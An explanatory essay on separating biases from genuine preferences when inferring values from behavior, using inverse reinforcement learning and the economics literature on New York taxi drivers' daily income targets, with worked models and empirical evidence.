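# Telling biases from genuine preferences when learning values from observed behavior: the case of taxi drivers' income targets

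## What it means to learn values from behavior, and why taxi drivers became the test case

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists often try to infer what people value from what they do. A shopper who buys tea when coffee costs the same presumably likes tea better, and economists call this kind of inference revealed preference. Computer scientists use a similar method for long sequences of choices, called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which a program estimates a person's goals from a record of their actions. Both methods are less reliable when people act against their own interests, because a mistake that someone makes regularly looks much like a preference.

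Taxi drivers in New York are a much-studied example. Suppose a driver earns $20 an hour on a slow Tuesday and works nine hours, then earns $30 an hour on a busy Thursday and goes home after six. He makes $180 each day, or $360 in total. If he had worked seven and a half hours on both days, he would have made $375 for the same fifteen hours. An observer who has only these figures could conclude that the driver cares about reaching $180 and prefers a free evening once he has it. The observer could equally conclude that he has ordinary preferences for money and rest, and that stopping at $180 is a poor way to satisfy them. It's also possible that heavy traffic wore him out on Thursday, or that he had a dinner to go to. In 1997, four economists proposed that New York drivers quit when they reach a daily target. Economists have since disputed whether drivers behave this way and what it would reveal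 about them if they did.

### Preferences, biases and heuristics

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to an agent and ranks one thing against another. On this definition, a choice is evidence of a preference, not the preference itself. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without reference to mental states. Economists have largely not gone that far. His definition would also rule out in advance the possibility that the driver goes home by mistake, since he would by definition prefer whatever he chose.

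A bias is a systematic gap between what a person does and what would serve that person's own values. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many observations, but a bias keeps shifting behavior in the same direction. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

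A heuristic is a simple rule, such as "stop at $180," that someone follows instead of working out the best choice. This rule saves thought and may keep a driver from going home early on dull days. A heuristic produces a bias only if it regularly leads the person away from what they want.

So we need to find out both what process made the driver stop and whether that process expresses his values. He might have weighed money against fatigue, for instance, or compared the day's takings with a target. A researcher could prove that he compares his takings with a target of $180 and still not know whether he would be glad to be rid of the habit.

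Choices do sometimes expose a mistake. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, imagine a woman betting on a coin. If she has seen no flips, she prefers a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails to one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. After three heads in a row, she switches to the second bet, which has a lower total payoff across the two outcomes but pays more on tails. She believes that tails is "due", which is the gambler's fallacy; it would be odd to explain the switch by a new fondness for tails. An observer who knows about this false belief can interpret her other choices correctly. Suppose that after three heads she turns down five oranges on heads and five apples on tails in favor of four apples on heads and four oranges on tails. She is giving up fruit to get oranges on the side she thinks is likely, so she must like oranges better,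 even though her false belief makes this a poor way to get them.

The argument works only in a setting where the preference is obvious beforehand, as it is with coins and money. The driver's preference isn't obvious, because how much he cares about reaching $180 is the question in dispute.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Ng and Russell were the first to state IRL formally. Their 2000 paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defines it as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts from a reward function and looks for the behavior that collects the most reward.

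The formalism describes the world as a set of states, and the agent picks an action in each one. For a driver who has just dropped off a passenger, the state might include the time, his location, the hours he has driven and the money he has made. He can look for another fare or go home. A transition function gives the probability of each next state, such as being on a short trip across Manhattan or a $52 run to the airport. The reward function assigns a number to each step, perhaps the money earned minus the effort of earning it, and a discount rate makes later rewards count for less. A policy describes the driver's whole pattern of behavior by giving the probability of each action in each state, including states the observer never saw.

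In the version that Steinhardt and Evans set out in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, the observer knows the states, actions and transitions, has a list of states with the action taken in each, and wants the reward function R. Bayes' rule then gives

P(R | record) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

P(R) is how plausible the observer found the reward function R before seeing any data. Each of the other factors is a likelihood, the probability that the driver would have taken that action in that state if R were what he valued. A reward function becomes more plausible when it makes the recorded actions probable.

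Nobody can compute such a likelihood without assuming something about how rewards turn into actions. This assumed process, with whatever biases it includes, is the planner; Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it the behavioural model. The simplest planner always takes the best action. People don't, so many IRL methods assume noisy optimality instead, most commonly in a form known as Boltzmann rationality:

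P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect from taking action a now and choosing optimally afterwards, and the sum runs over all the available actions. The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. When β is zero, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, it comes closer to always picking the best action.

Suppose a driver can either go home, which has value 0, or keep driving, which has value 2. If β is 1, the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12, that the driver goes home. If β is 3, the probability drops to about 0.002.

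An observer can use the same model to infer the driver's reward function from the driver's choices. Say the observer considers two reward functions equally likely. Under "money", driving on is worth 2, as before, and under "leisure" it is worth −1. With β at 1, the driver goes home with probability 0.12 under "money" and 0.73 under "leisure". Seeing the driver go home early once raises the probability of "leisure" from 50 to 86 percent, and seeing it twice more on similar evenings raises it to 99.6 percent.

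But suppose that "money" correctly describes what the driver cares about, and he leaves early because he follows a bad rule. The calculation gives the same result. Because the model can't represent a rule, it treats each early departure as an independent mistake. Three such mistakes in a row are very unlikely, so the model infers a love of leisure that the driver doesn't have. An observer who estimates β along with the reward could instead conclude that the driver is erratic, which is also wrong.

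### Reference dependence and loss aversion

The idea that a driver might care about a target comes from psychology. Decision analysts usually describe a $20 bet on a coin toss as a choice between keeping one's present wealth and an even chance of having $20 more or $20 less. In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, Kahneman and Tversky (1984) considered this unrealistic because people think of small outcomes as gains and losses, and rarely as states of wealth. Reference dependence means judging an outcome partly by its distance from a reference point, not only by its level. Kahneman and Tversky also argued that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size, which they called loss aversion. Most of the undergraduates in one of their samples refused to bet $10 on a coin toss if they could win less than $30.

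These ideas began in prospect theory, a theory of gambles that the two psychologists published in 1979. Tversky and Kahneman (1991), in *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, extended them to choices without risk, and economists applied this version to people who trade hours for money. A driver's reference point might be an income target for the day. If the target is $180, a day that ends at $160 counts as a $20 loss and a day that ends at $200 as a $20 gain, and the loss matters more to him than the gain. A $10 fare is therefore worth more to him below $180 than above it, while the work it takes stays the same. That makes $180 a natural place to stop, and he reaches it earlier on a busy day. Economists model this by adding gain-loss utility, which depends on the distance from the reference point, to the ordinary consumption utility of income and effort. In the neoclassical model of labor supply,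 the driver weighs income against effort without a reference point.

It is not obvious whether a person who feels this way is making an error. Kahneman and Tversky presumed that people are entitled to their own values, but one of their experiments shows that such feelings can lead people to choose a worse option. Participants made two choices together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of winning $1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss, which 73 percent chose, add up to a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The other two options add up to the same chances of winning $250 or losing $750, which is $10 better either way. When Kahneman and Tversky showed people the two totals, everyone picked the better one.

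A driver who treats each day's income separately may be doing something similar when he ends the week with $360 instead of $375. Deciding one day at a time, instead of over a month or a lifetime, is called narrow bracketing. But Kahneman and Tversky also allowed that frustration and satisfaction may be legitimate consequences of a choice. If they are, a preference that takes them into account is not clearly a mistake. A driver who enjoys reaching his daily target gets that enjoyment in return for the missing $15. Kahneman and Tversky distinguished the weight an outcome has in a decision from the pleasure or pain it brings when it happens, and a record of choices is direct evidence only of the weight.

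### New York cabs and their records

Most employees cannot leave work when they feel like it, so we can infer little about what they want from their hours. A New York cabdriver has much more freedom. According to *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (Farber, 2014), a driver who does not own his cab typically leases one for a fixed period, usually 12 hours. He pays a fixed fee plus fuel, keeps all the fares and tips, and works as much or as little of the shift as he likes. *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points* (Thakral and Tô, 2021) puts the legal cap on the fee in 2013 at roughly $130 a shift. The driver owes the same fee whether he drives for four hours or eleven, so in the neoclassical model it does not affect whether he takes one more passenger. He only has to weigh what he expects to earn by continuing against the effort of driving.

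A taxi driver can choose to stop or continue after every trip. A typical shift in Thakral and Tô's data has 22 trips, with a median fare of $9.50. Their 2013 sample has more than 5.8 million shifts by more than 37,000 drivers, or about 3,400 of these decisions per driver that year.

Early researchers worked from trip sheets, paper forms on which drivers wrote down the fare, times and places of each trip. The sheets were hard to read, and only a limited number were available. Later the Taxi and Limousine Commission, the city's regulator, required every cab to carry a device that records the same information electronically. Encrypted license numbers let researchers follow a driver from shift to shift without learning who he is. The raw file for 2013 holds about 173 million trips by some 41,000 drivers.

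These files are large but have gaps. The devices record tips only on card payments, and passengers paid about 46 percent of fares in cash in 2013. Farber could not distinguish drivers who lease their cabs from drivers who own them, and the two groups may face different incentives. The files don't mark where a shift ends, so Farber, and later Thakral and Tô, assume that one has ended when more than six hours pass between trips. Two drivers also commonly share a cab and change over at around 5 a.m. and 5 p.m., so a day driver who stops at 4:45 p.m. may want to stop working or may have to hand the cab to the night driver. The data don't record drivers' income targets, their expectations or their reasons for stopping.

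### Too little data, failed identification and misspecification

An observer who tries to infer values from these files can fail for different reasons, and more data helps with only one of them, which is chance. Ten shifts by one driver may happen to look like income targeting. The electronic records contain many more shifts, which will correct that error.

Observing more shifts doesn't help if two explanations predict the same behavior in every situation the data could cover. Identification is the question of whether ideal data of a given kind would single out one explanation. Skalse and Abate define two reward functions as indistinguishable if the behavioral model produces the same data from both, even with infinite data. This happens under Boltzmann rationality, where the formula uses only the product of β and the worth of driving on. A careless driver with β at 1 for whom driving on is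 worth 2 goes home exactly as often as a careful driver with β at 2 for whom it is worth 1, so no number of observed evenings will tell them apart.

Kőszegi and Rabin find a deeper version of the problem in the study of well-being. If someone always chooses candy when offered both candy and an apple, her choices between the two cannot show whether she would be happier without the candy there to tempt her.

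Skalse and Abate point out that an application can often tolerate ambiguity about people's values if all the remaining explanations of their behavior lead to the same result. For example, a regulator can forecast how many cabs will be on the road at six o'clock without knowing whether drivers endorse their income targets, but someone who wants to advise a driver to ignore his target needs to know whether he endorses it.

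Misspecification means that the true process lies outside the set of models the observer is fitting. In Skalse and Abate's notation, roughly, a driver with reward function R produces the data g(R), while the observer assumes a different process f and infers a reward function R′ such that f(R′) = g(R). If f and g differ, R′ may be far from R no matter how long the record is. This happened with the driver whose bad rule looked like a love of leisure. The observer ended up 99.6 percent sure of the wrong explanation, and nothing in the calculation revealed the error.

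An observer can misread a driver's behaviour even with a correct view of his psychology. Steinhardt and Evans list mistakes about which actions the agent can take, what information the agent has, and what long-term plans the agent is following. An observer who doesn't know about the five o'clock changeover makes the first kind of mistake, and will infer that a driver who has to return the car dislikes evening work. Better models reduce such errors, but Skalse and Abate do not expect anyone to write a behavioural model that is free of them. They ask whether a nearly correct model of a person yields a nearly correct account of what the person values.

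## Writing down the rival explanations of a driver's day

Suppose a driver earns $32 an hour one day and goes home after seven and a half hours, having made $240. At least four different kinds of driver could have done this.

The neoclassical driver weighs what another hour would earn against how tired it would make him, and that day he happened to stop at $240. The loss-averse driver weighs the same things but also dislikes falling short of $240, so he keeps driving until he reaches it and then loses interest. The rule-follower has the same values as the neoclassical driver but goes home at $240 out of habit. The committed driver knows in the morning that he will be tempted to quit in the afternoon, so he sets a $240 target to keep himself going.

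The target is a bias for the rule-follower, but it helps the committed driver get what he wants. For the loss-averse driver, reaching the target is part of what he wants, at least if we take his dislike of falling short at face value. A good adviser would tell the rule-follower to forget the target and the committed driver to keep it. The adviser can't identify the type of driver from one evening's record, but the four types may behave differently on other days.

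### Farber's model of the loss-averse driver

Farber gives the loss-averse driver a utility function with a kink at the target. Let W be his hourly earnings, h his hours, Y = W × h his income for the day and T his target. Then

U = (1 + α)(Y − T) − θh^(1+ν)/(1 + ν) if Y is below T

U = (1 − α)(Y − T) − θh^(1+ν)/(1 + ν) if Y is at or above T

The second term is the driver's dislike of work. The number θ sets how strong it is, and ν sets how fast it grows as the day goes on. The number α is the size of the kink. If α is 0.2, an extra dollar is worth 1.2 to the driver below the target and 0.8 above it. If α is zero, there is no kink and the driver is neoclassical.

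The model assumes that W stays the same all day and that the driver knows it. Real earnings vary from hour to hour, and Farber concedes that this makes studies of daily hours not fully appropriate. But the simplification lets us work out exactly when the driver stops.

Another hour of driving brings in W dollars and costs θh^ν in effort. On a poor day, the driver gives up before he reaches the target. Each dollar still counts for 1 + α, so he stops when (1 + α)W = θh^ν, which gives

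h = ((1 + α)W/θ)^(1/ν)

Both his hours and his income rise with W in this range. At some wage his income just reaches T. Setting W × h equal to T and solving for W gives that wage:

W* = (θ/(1 + α))^(1/(1+ν)) × T^(ν/(1+ν))

On a very good day he passes the target and keeps driving, with each dollar now counting for 1 − α. The same steps give h = ((1 − α)W/θ)^(1/ν), and the lowest wage at which he goes past the target is

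W** = (θ/(1 − α))^(1/(1+ν)) × T^(ν/(1+ν))

When his hourly earnings W are between W* and W**, the driver stops exactly at his target T, because another dollar is worth more to him than the effort of earning it just before he reaches the target and less just after. He therefore works T/W hours, and a 1 percent increase in hourly earnings shortens his day by about 1 percent, which is a wage elasticity of −1. Outside this band the elasticity is 1/ν, which is positive and the same as for a neoclassical driver.

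For example, let ν = 1, θ = 3.75, α = 0.2 and T = $240. Then W* is about $27.39 and W** is about $33.54. The table shows the hours that three of the drivers work at four wages. The neoclassical driver has the same θ and ν, and the rule-follower always stops at $240.

| Hourly earnings | Neoclassical driver | Loss-averse driver | Rule-follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 6.67 | 8.00 | 9.60 |
| $28 | 7.47 | 8.57 | 8.57 |
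| $32 | 8.53 | 7.50 | 7.50 |
| $36 | 9.60 | 7.68 | 6.67 |

At $25 an hour, the loss-averse driver works longer than the neoclassical driver but stops short of his target after eight hours, with $200. At $36 he passes his target and goes home with about $276. His hours fall as the wage rises only in the middle of the wage range, so a researcher who fits a single elasticity to all his days will get an estimate that depends on how many of those days had wages in that middle range.

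The width of the band depends on the size of the kink, α. Farber's formulas give W**/W* = ((1 + α)/(1 − α))^(1/(1+ν)), which is about 1.22 here. If α were 0.05, the band would run only from $29.28 to $30.78, and the driver would look neoclassical on most days. In an experiment in *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't* (2026), workers who could see that their pay differed from what they had expected responded about twice as strongly to a shortfall as to an excess. This supports the idea of a kink, but the reference point was a wage and not a day's income, so we can't infer from it how large α is for a cabdriver.

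A loss-averse driver's hours may also not fall. Crawford and Meng (2011), in *New York City Cab Drivers' Labor Supply Revisited*, add a target for hours, so that working past it also counts as a loss. Suppose the driver in the example has a target of eight hours as well as $240, and losses of either kind weigh one and a half times as much as gains. He then works eight hours whether he earns $28 or $32 an hour. An elasticity of zero inside the band would therefore be evidence against a pure income target, but not against reference dependence in general.

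### The driver who follows a rule

The loss-averse driver and the rule-follower work identical hours at $28 an hour and at $32. An observer who has only seen days between $27.39 and $33.54 cannot distinguish them, however many such days there are. Their hours differ when the wage is unusually low or high. At $25, the rule-follower works 9.6 hours to reach his $240, while the loss-averse driver goes home sooner. At $36, the rule-follower goes home an hour before the loss-averse driver.

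Since the rule-follower has neoclassical values, we can calculate what he loses by following the rule. Over one day at each of the four wages, he earns $960 in 32.3 hours, and the neoclassical driver earns about $994 in almost the same time. If we also count the effort, his loss is equivalent to about $16 on each of the $25 and $36 days and about $2 on each of the other two. A driver who follows this rule in ordinary weeks loses very little and may never notice.

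Unusual days offer a clean test only if the rule is rigid, and few people would drive for ten hours on a badly paid day to reach a round number. Suppose the rule-follower settles for $200 when the day pays $25 an hour, and stays until he has about $276 when it pays $36. His hours then match the loss-averse driver's at all four wages. He could adjust his target in the same way for every other wage, since any pattern of hours can be written as a rule about how much to earn at each wage. A rule with a freely adjustable target therefore makes no predictions, because it fits any hours he might work. A researcher who wants to test the rule, or to infer a reward function from the driver's hours, has to specify in advance how the target changes.

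### What the kink leaves open

Even if we knew that the driver was loss-averse, we could not infer from his hours how he would behave without the target. In Farber's function, the gain-loss utility is α(Y − T) below the target and −α(Y − T) above it. Both are negative, so taken literally, the driver dislikes exceeding his $240 target as much as falling short of it by the same amount. This seems odd, since exceeding the target means he earned more than he aimed for.

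We can describe the same driver differently by dividing Farber's utility function by 0.8, since dividing by a positive number does not change any choice. A dollar above the target is now worth exactly 1, a dollar below it is worth 1.5, and θ rises from 3.75 to about 4.69. In this description, the driver values income above the target in full, dislikes falling short of it, and finds work more tiring. He still works the same hours as before at every wage.

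If the driver stopped caring about the target, he would work 9.6 hours at $36 an hour according to the first description and 7.68 according to the second. His record is consistent with both, because he had a target on every day it covers.

Crawford and Meng have a related difficulty. They cannot separately estimate η, the weight of gain-loss utility in their model, and λ, how much more losses matter than gains, because the driver's choices depend on the two only through the combination 1 − η + ηλ. This combination is 1.5 for a driver who gives gain-loss utility half the total weight and counts losses double, and also for one who gives it a quarter of the weight and counts losses triple. Crawford and Meng can still estimate the combination and test whether it differs from 1, its neoclassical value.

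### The driver who uses a target to keep working

The temptation to quit early is an example of what economists call present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to what is happening now. Because driving is tiring now and the money is useful later, a driver may plan in the morning to work eight hours but decide in the afternoon that six are enough.

A simple model in Koch and Nafziger's *Motivational Goal Bracketing* (2017) shows how a target could help. Effort e brings an immediate burden of e²/2 and a later benefit of e. Someone planning ahead would choose e = 1, where the added burden of a little more effort equals its added benefit. When the time comes to work, he counts later benefits at only a fraction φ of their value, so he chooses e = φ. Now suppose he has set himself a goal and will later feel one unit of disappointment for every unit by which he missed it. More effort then brings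 the benefit and also spares him disappointment, so he is willing to work up to 2φ. With φ at 0.8, he does 0.8 without a goal but can hold himself to the 1 he planned if he sets one. With φ at 0.4, the highest goal he can keep is 0.8, so he falls short of his plan whatever goal he sets.

The goal works as a commitment only because missing it hurts, so the committed driver is also loss-averse. Suvorov and van de Ven (2008) had already combined the two ideas and suggested that loss aversion may have evolved partly because it helps people control themselves.

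The theory also explains why a driver would set a daily target, which otherwise looks wasteful. A driver with a weekly target can go home early on Monday and promise himself to make it up on Thursday. Koch and Nafziger (2016), in *Goals and bracketing under mental accounting*, prove that a daily income target is the best choice for a present-biased driver in a simplified version of the New York setting. They also ran an online experiment in which students could earn money over five days by counting the zeros in tables. Students with daily goals counted about 33 percent more tables than students with a weekly goal. The difference disappeared once Koch and Nafziger controlled for how high the goals were, which suggests that students with daily goals worked more because they aimed higher. Students who weren't asked to set goals did somewhat less than the others, but the difference was not significant.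 The experiment is therefore better evidence about the choice between daily and weekly goals than about whether goals help.

Suppose the committed driver in the $240 example counts later money at 80 percent and has the same effort cost as the neoclassical driver. At $30 an hour he plans to work eight hours and earn $240, but without a target he quits after 6.4 hours with $192. Now suppose he sets a target of $240, and each dollar he falls short will bring him 50 cents' worth of disappointment. At the moment of choice, another dollar is then worth 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 below the target and 0.8 above it. These values match Farber's function with α at 0.2, so he works the same hours as the loss-averse driver at every wage.

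A target might also make the work more bearable. Dupas, Robinson and Saavedra (2016), in *The Daily Grind*, studied bicycle-taxi drivers in western Kenya, who carry passengers on single-speed bicycles in tropical heat. They propose that a target acts as a painkiller, making effort less unpleasant until the driver reaches it. In the example, if θ is about 4.69 and the target reduces the unpleasantness of effort by a third, the driver again works the same hours as the loss-averse driver.

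So the same record could belong to a man who would still work eight hours at $30 if he forgot about the target, or to one who would go home after 6.4. Estimates for the Kenyan drivers show that what a driver does without a target can affect his earnings. In *Daily Needs, Income Targets and Labor Supply*, Dupas and Robinson first described the targets as a heuristic that drivers adopt to keep themselves working, and estimated that drivers would earn 5 percent more by working a set number of hours each day. In their later paper with Saavedra, they simulated drivers with no target and found that these drivers would earn about 5 percent less. The two results are compatible, since the first compares the target with a fixed working day and the second with no target at all. A driver who gives up his target therefore needs another rule, such as fixed hours, to avoid earning less.

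Dupas and colleagues do not conclude that the target makes drivers better off. It does make them better off if it really eases the pain of cycling. But if drivers only act as though it does, the extra income may come from work that isn't worth the effort.

### Three changes that might separate the drivers

Researchers cannot tell the four drivers apart on ordinary days, so they look for changes that would affect them differently. One is a raise that the driver knows about beforehand, such as higher earnings on a busy holiday. Another is a surprise bonus of cash that he did not earn by driving. Researchers can also compare new drivers with experienced ones.

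| | A one-day raise he expects | A surprise cash bonus | Growing experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neoclassical driver | Works longer | No change | No change in how he decides |
| Loss-averse driver | Works longer if the target rises with his expectations; may work less if it is fixed | Goes home earlier if the bonus counts toward the target | Still dislikes losses, but has fewer surprises |
| Rule-follower | Works less if the target is fixed; no clear prediction if it is adjustable | Goes home earlier if the bonus counts toward the target | Drops the rule if he notices the cost |
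| Committed driver | Works longer if he sets a higher target that morning | No change if only earned money counts | Keeps the target as long as he is tempted to quit |

The first case is a raise, in which the driver's earnings go from $30 to $36 an hour for a day. The neoclassical driver goes from 8 hours to 9.6. With the target fixed at $240, the loss-averse driver works 7.68 hours and the rule-follower 6.67. But if the loss-averse driver's target is whatever he expects to earn, as Farber, and Crawford and Meng, assume, it rises to about $346 and he works 9.6 hours. The committed driver also works 9.6 hours if he sets his target to match his plan for the day. This is an example of Koch and Nafziger's point that goals can make people with self-control problems indistinguishable from people without them.

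The neoclassical prediction is clear only if the raise is temporary. A lasting raise makes the driver richer over his lifetime, which gives him a reason to work less. Farber cites an estimated elasticity of −0.2 for two lasting increases in New York taxi fares, in 1996 and 2004, and this effect can explain the estimate without an income target.

The bonus can show which money a driver counts toward his target, but a driver who ignores it could still be loss-averse, committed or following a rule about fares. A $30 windfall should not affect how long a neoclassical driver works, because it is tiny compared with his lifetime earnings. A driver who counts it toward his $240 target needs to earn only $210, so at $30 an hour he goes home after seven hours instead of eight. But a driver with a target may not count the bonus. In Kenya, Dupas and colleagues gave drivers unannounced lottery prizes,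 the larger of which exceeded an average day's income. The prizes had no effect on how much the drivers worked, yet the same drivers became more likely to stop work for the day once their fares had covered the cash they said they needed. The researchers infer that the target applies only to earned income.

Experience should help identify the rule-follower, because he is the only one of the four drivers who would be better off simply dropping his target, and so has a reason to learn. But targeting could also fade with experience in the loss-averse driver. As he gets better at predicting his earnings, his income departs less often from what he expected, so the kink affects fewer of his decisions. And if targeting persists, the driver may still be a rule-follower, because on most days the rule costs him only $2. Dupas and colleagues found no sign that experienced drivers in Kenya targeted less,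 but they had too few drivers to say much about it.

The neoclassical driver can also be mistaken for the others, even though he has no target. Bessone and Pugliese (2021), in *Can income targeting be explained by dynamic sample selection?*, imagine a worker whose energy varies from day to day in ways the researcher cannot see. After a badly paid morning he keeps working only if he feels energetic, but after a well-paid one he stays even when he is tired. The afternoons recorded after well-paid mornings therefore include more tired days, when he quits sooner. A researcher who compares the two sets of afternoons will find that he stops earlier after high earnings, which looks like reaching a target but is caused by tiredness.

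## Measuring whether drivers work less on high-wage days

If drivers work to a daily income target, they should go home earlier on days that pay well. *Labor Supply of New York City Cab Drivers* (Camerer, Babcock and colleagues, 1997) looked for this pattern in three sets of trip sheets. According to Farber, the smallest set covered 70 shifts by 13 drivers in spring 1994, another covered 1,044 shifts by 484 drivers over eight days in autumn 1990, and the third covered 712 shifts over three days in November 1988, each by a different driver.

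The researchers measured the hours in each shift from the first pickup to the last drop-off, and divided the day's fares by those hours to get an average hourly wage. They then fitted a line predicting the logarithm of hours from the logarithm of the wage, so that the slope of the line is the wage elasticity. They controlled for weather, weekends and day or night shifts, and in some versions for each driver's usual hours. The slopes ranged from −0.19 to −0.62, so when the hourly wage was 10 percent higher, shifts were about 2 to 6 percent shorter.

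The neoclassical model predicts longer shifts when a wage increase is temporary, as the increases in the data were. Wages were similar from hour to hour within a day but largely unrelated from one day to the next. A driver who had a good morning could therefore expect to earn more per hour that afternoon than on a typical later day, which gave him a reason to work longer that day.

### Division bias

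The wage in this regression is the day's income divided by the day's hours, so any mistake in the hours also affects the wage. Suppose a driver works eight hours and earns $240 on both Tuesday and Wednesday, but writes down the wrong time for his last drop-off each day, so that his sheets show seven and a half hours on Tuesday and eight and a half on Wednesday. His recorded wage is then $32 on Tuesday and $28.24 on Wednesday. Although his actual wage and hours were the same on both days, he seems to have worked 12 percent less on a day that paid 13 percent more, which is an elasticity of exactly −1 when the changes are measured in logarithms.

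Economists call this division bias. It is especially awkward here because an income target also produces an elasticity of −1. If the true elasticity is ε, and mistakes in hours cause a share s of the variation in recorded wages, then the regression gives roughly

(1 − s) × ε − s

If the true elasticity is 0.5, the estimate falls to zero when a third of the variation comes from mistakes. When half of it does, the estimate is −0.25, and drivers who work longer on good days look like mild income targeters.

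Camerer and colleagues knew about the problem and addressed it with an instrumental variable, which is something correlated with a driver's wage but unrelated to the mistakes on his own trip sheet. Their instrument was the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of other drivers' earnings on the same date. They used these figures to predict each driver's wage, then related his hours to the predicted wage. If a driver writes down the wrong time, other drivers' earnings don't change, so his predicted wage doesn't either.

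With the instrument, the elasticity in the 1994 sample was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the two larger samples it was between −0.93 and −1.31, more negative than without the instrument. Division bias can't explain that drop, because it pulls estimates toward −1 and removing it should have made them less negative. The true elasticity may have been near −1, with errors in recorded income, such as missing tips, having pulled the first estimates toward zero. Alternatively, the instrument may have had problems of its own.

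### What the instrument leaves in

The instrument varies mainly between dates, since drivers working on the same date have nearly the same colleagues. The 712 shifts from 1988 therefore amount to a comparison of little more than three days, and one unusual day could determine the result.

Suppose there is a big match on television one evening. Many drivers stay at home, and the rest stop early to see the end. Passengers keep coming, so the few cabs on the street earn $34 an hour instead of $30. Each driver's predicted wage is high because it is based on other drivers' earnings, and his hours are short. The estimated slope of hours against wages is negative even if every one of these drivers would work longer for more money on an ordinary evening. The wage rose because drivers wanted to watch the match, and an instrument made from other drivers' wages can't remove a cause that they all share.

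Treating the day's wage as a single number is also a problem because, as Crawford and Meng point out, a neoclassical driver's response to a good morning depends on what he can infer from it about the afternoon. If good mornings predict good afternoons, as in the 1997 data, he should work longer. If they predict nothing, as was roughly true in a later set of New York trip sheets, his morning earnings give him no reason to stay or leave, and his elasticity should be near zero. His elasticity would be strongly negative only if good mornings preceded very bad afternoons, to a degree that Crawford and Meng consider implausible. An elasticity of zero is therefore evidence against the neoclassical model in the 1997 data, but it is what the model predicts for the later trip sheets.

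Camerer and colleagues favored income targets as the explanation partly because some drivers had told them about such targets. They found the negative relationship both for drivers who owned their cabs and for drivers who didn't. But in their closing paragraph, which Collins (2014) quotes in *Finding taxis on rainy days*, they called for studies of other data before anyone ruled out that the result was "an artifact of measurement or the special circumstances of cabdrivers".

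### Five million shifts

Farber repeated the analysis with the electronic records for 2009 to 2013. He drew two fifteenths of the drivers at random, giving him 8,802 drivers and just over five million shifts, about 2,800 times as many shifts as in the three earlier samples combined. He used the average earnings of a separate random group of drivers on the same date as his instrument.

He got an elasticity of −0.10 when he related hours directly to the recorded wage, controlling for the calendar and each driver's usual hours. With the instrument, the estimate for the same shifts was 0.59 overall, 0.37 for day shifts and 0.63 for night shifts.

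If mistakes in recorded hours were the only reason for the gap between −0.10 and 0.59, the formula above implies that they caused 43 percent of the variation in recorded wages. That much error is hard to believe in an electronic record, even though Farber found some trips that ended before they started. Unrecorded breaks may explain part of the gap, and luck may explain another part. A driver who catches several good fares in a row has a high average wage that day, but no reason to expect his luck to continue and so no reason to stay out longer. The instrument excludes his luck and captures only what made the day good for everyone.

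A positive average could still hide income targeting if drivers expected most wage changes, because a target based on a driver's expectations makes him quit early only after a surprise. Farber therefore split the variation in average hourly earnings across the 43,824 hours of the five years. About 77 percent followed the calendar, mostly the hour of the day and the day of the week, and another 11 percent came from lasting changes such as the September 2012 fare increase. The remaining 12 percent was surprise. Even if every driver had such a target, it could affect only his response to that 12 percent.

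The estimate of 0.59 excludes most of the expected variation in wages, because the regression controls for the day of the week, the week of the year, holidays and the fare increase. The remaining variation is largely unexpected, and drivers worked longer when it raised their wages.

Farber also looked at the days on which a loss-averse driver would be most likely to stop at his target. If the kink parameter α is 0.2 and the driver's elasticity on other days is 0.5, Farber's formulas imply that he stops at his target when the wage is between about 6 percent below and 8 percent above what he expected. (Farber himself gives a wider band, from 15 percent below to 12 percent above.) Most days should fall inside either band, since the city's average wage was within 7 percent of the wage predicted from the calendar on nine days out of ten. If the city's drivers were loss-averse with kinks of this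 size, the elasticity should have been near −1 on almost any ordinary day. But on the half of the days when the wage was closest to the prediction, less than 2 percent above or below it, the elasticity was still 0.38, compared with 0.58 on the other half. The lower figure is a faint hint of reference dependence, as Farber notes, but it is far from −1.

The records are large enough that Farber could estimate a separate elasticity for each of 1,267 drivers with at least 750 day shifts and 1,205 with at least 750 night shifts. About 25 percent of the day drivers and 11 percent of the night drivers had negative elasticities. These shares are probably too high, because a driver whose true elasticity is slightly positive will sometimes get a negative estimate by chance. Only about 2 percent of day drivers and 0.2 percent of night drivers had estimates below −0.25, and almost none had estimates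 below −0.5.

Night drivers had higher elasticities than day drivers, averaging 0.32 against 0.11, which is evidence against income targets. Because of the afternoon changeover, day drivers can't stay out much longer however the day is going. Night drivers usually stop before they have to, so they are freer to act on what they learn during the shift. If they had income targets, they would go home early on good nights and stay late on bad ones, which would make their elasticities lower than the day drivers'. New drivers had lower elasticities than experienced drivers, but theirs were also positive.

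### Taxis in the rain

Many people know the income target from a story about rain. Farber (2015), in *Why Can't You Find a Taxi in the Rain?*, quotes a 2009 version in which demand rises on rainy days, so drivers reach their daily goal sooner and go home just when people need them. Collins notes that the story wasn't in the 1997 article and became attached to it later.

The income-target explanation works only if drivers earn more per hour when it rains, and Farber found that they don't. He matched the taxi records to hourly rainfall in Central Park. In rainy hours, cabs spent 4.8 percent more time with a passenger on board, so demand rose relative to supply. But traffic was slower, and cabs covered 2.4 percent fewer miles with passengers. Since the fare depends mostly on distance, the two effects canceled out, and the estimated difference in hourly earnings was 0.03 percent, with a standard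 error of 0.2 percent.

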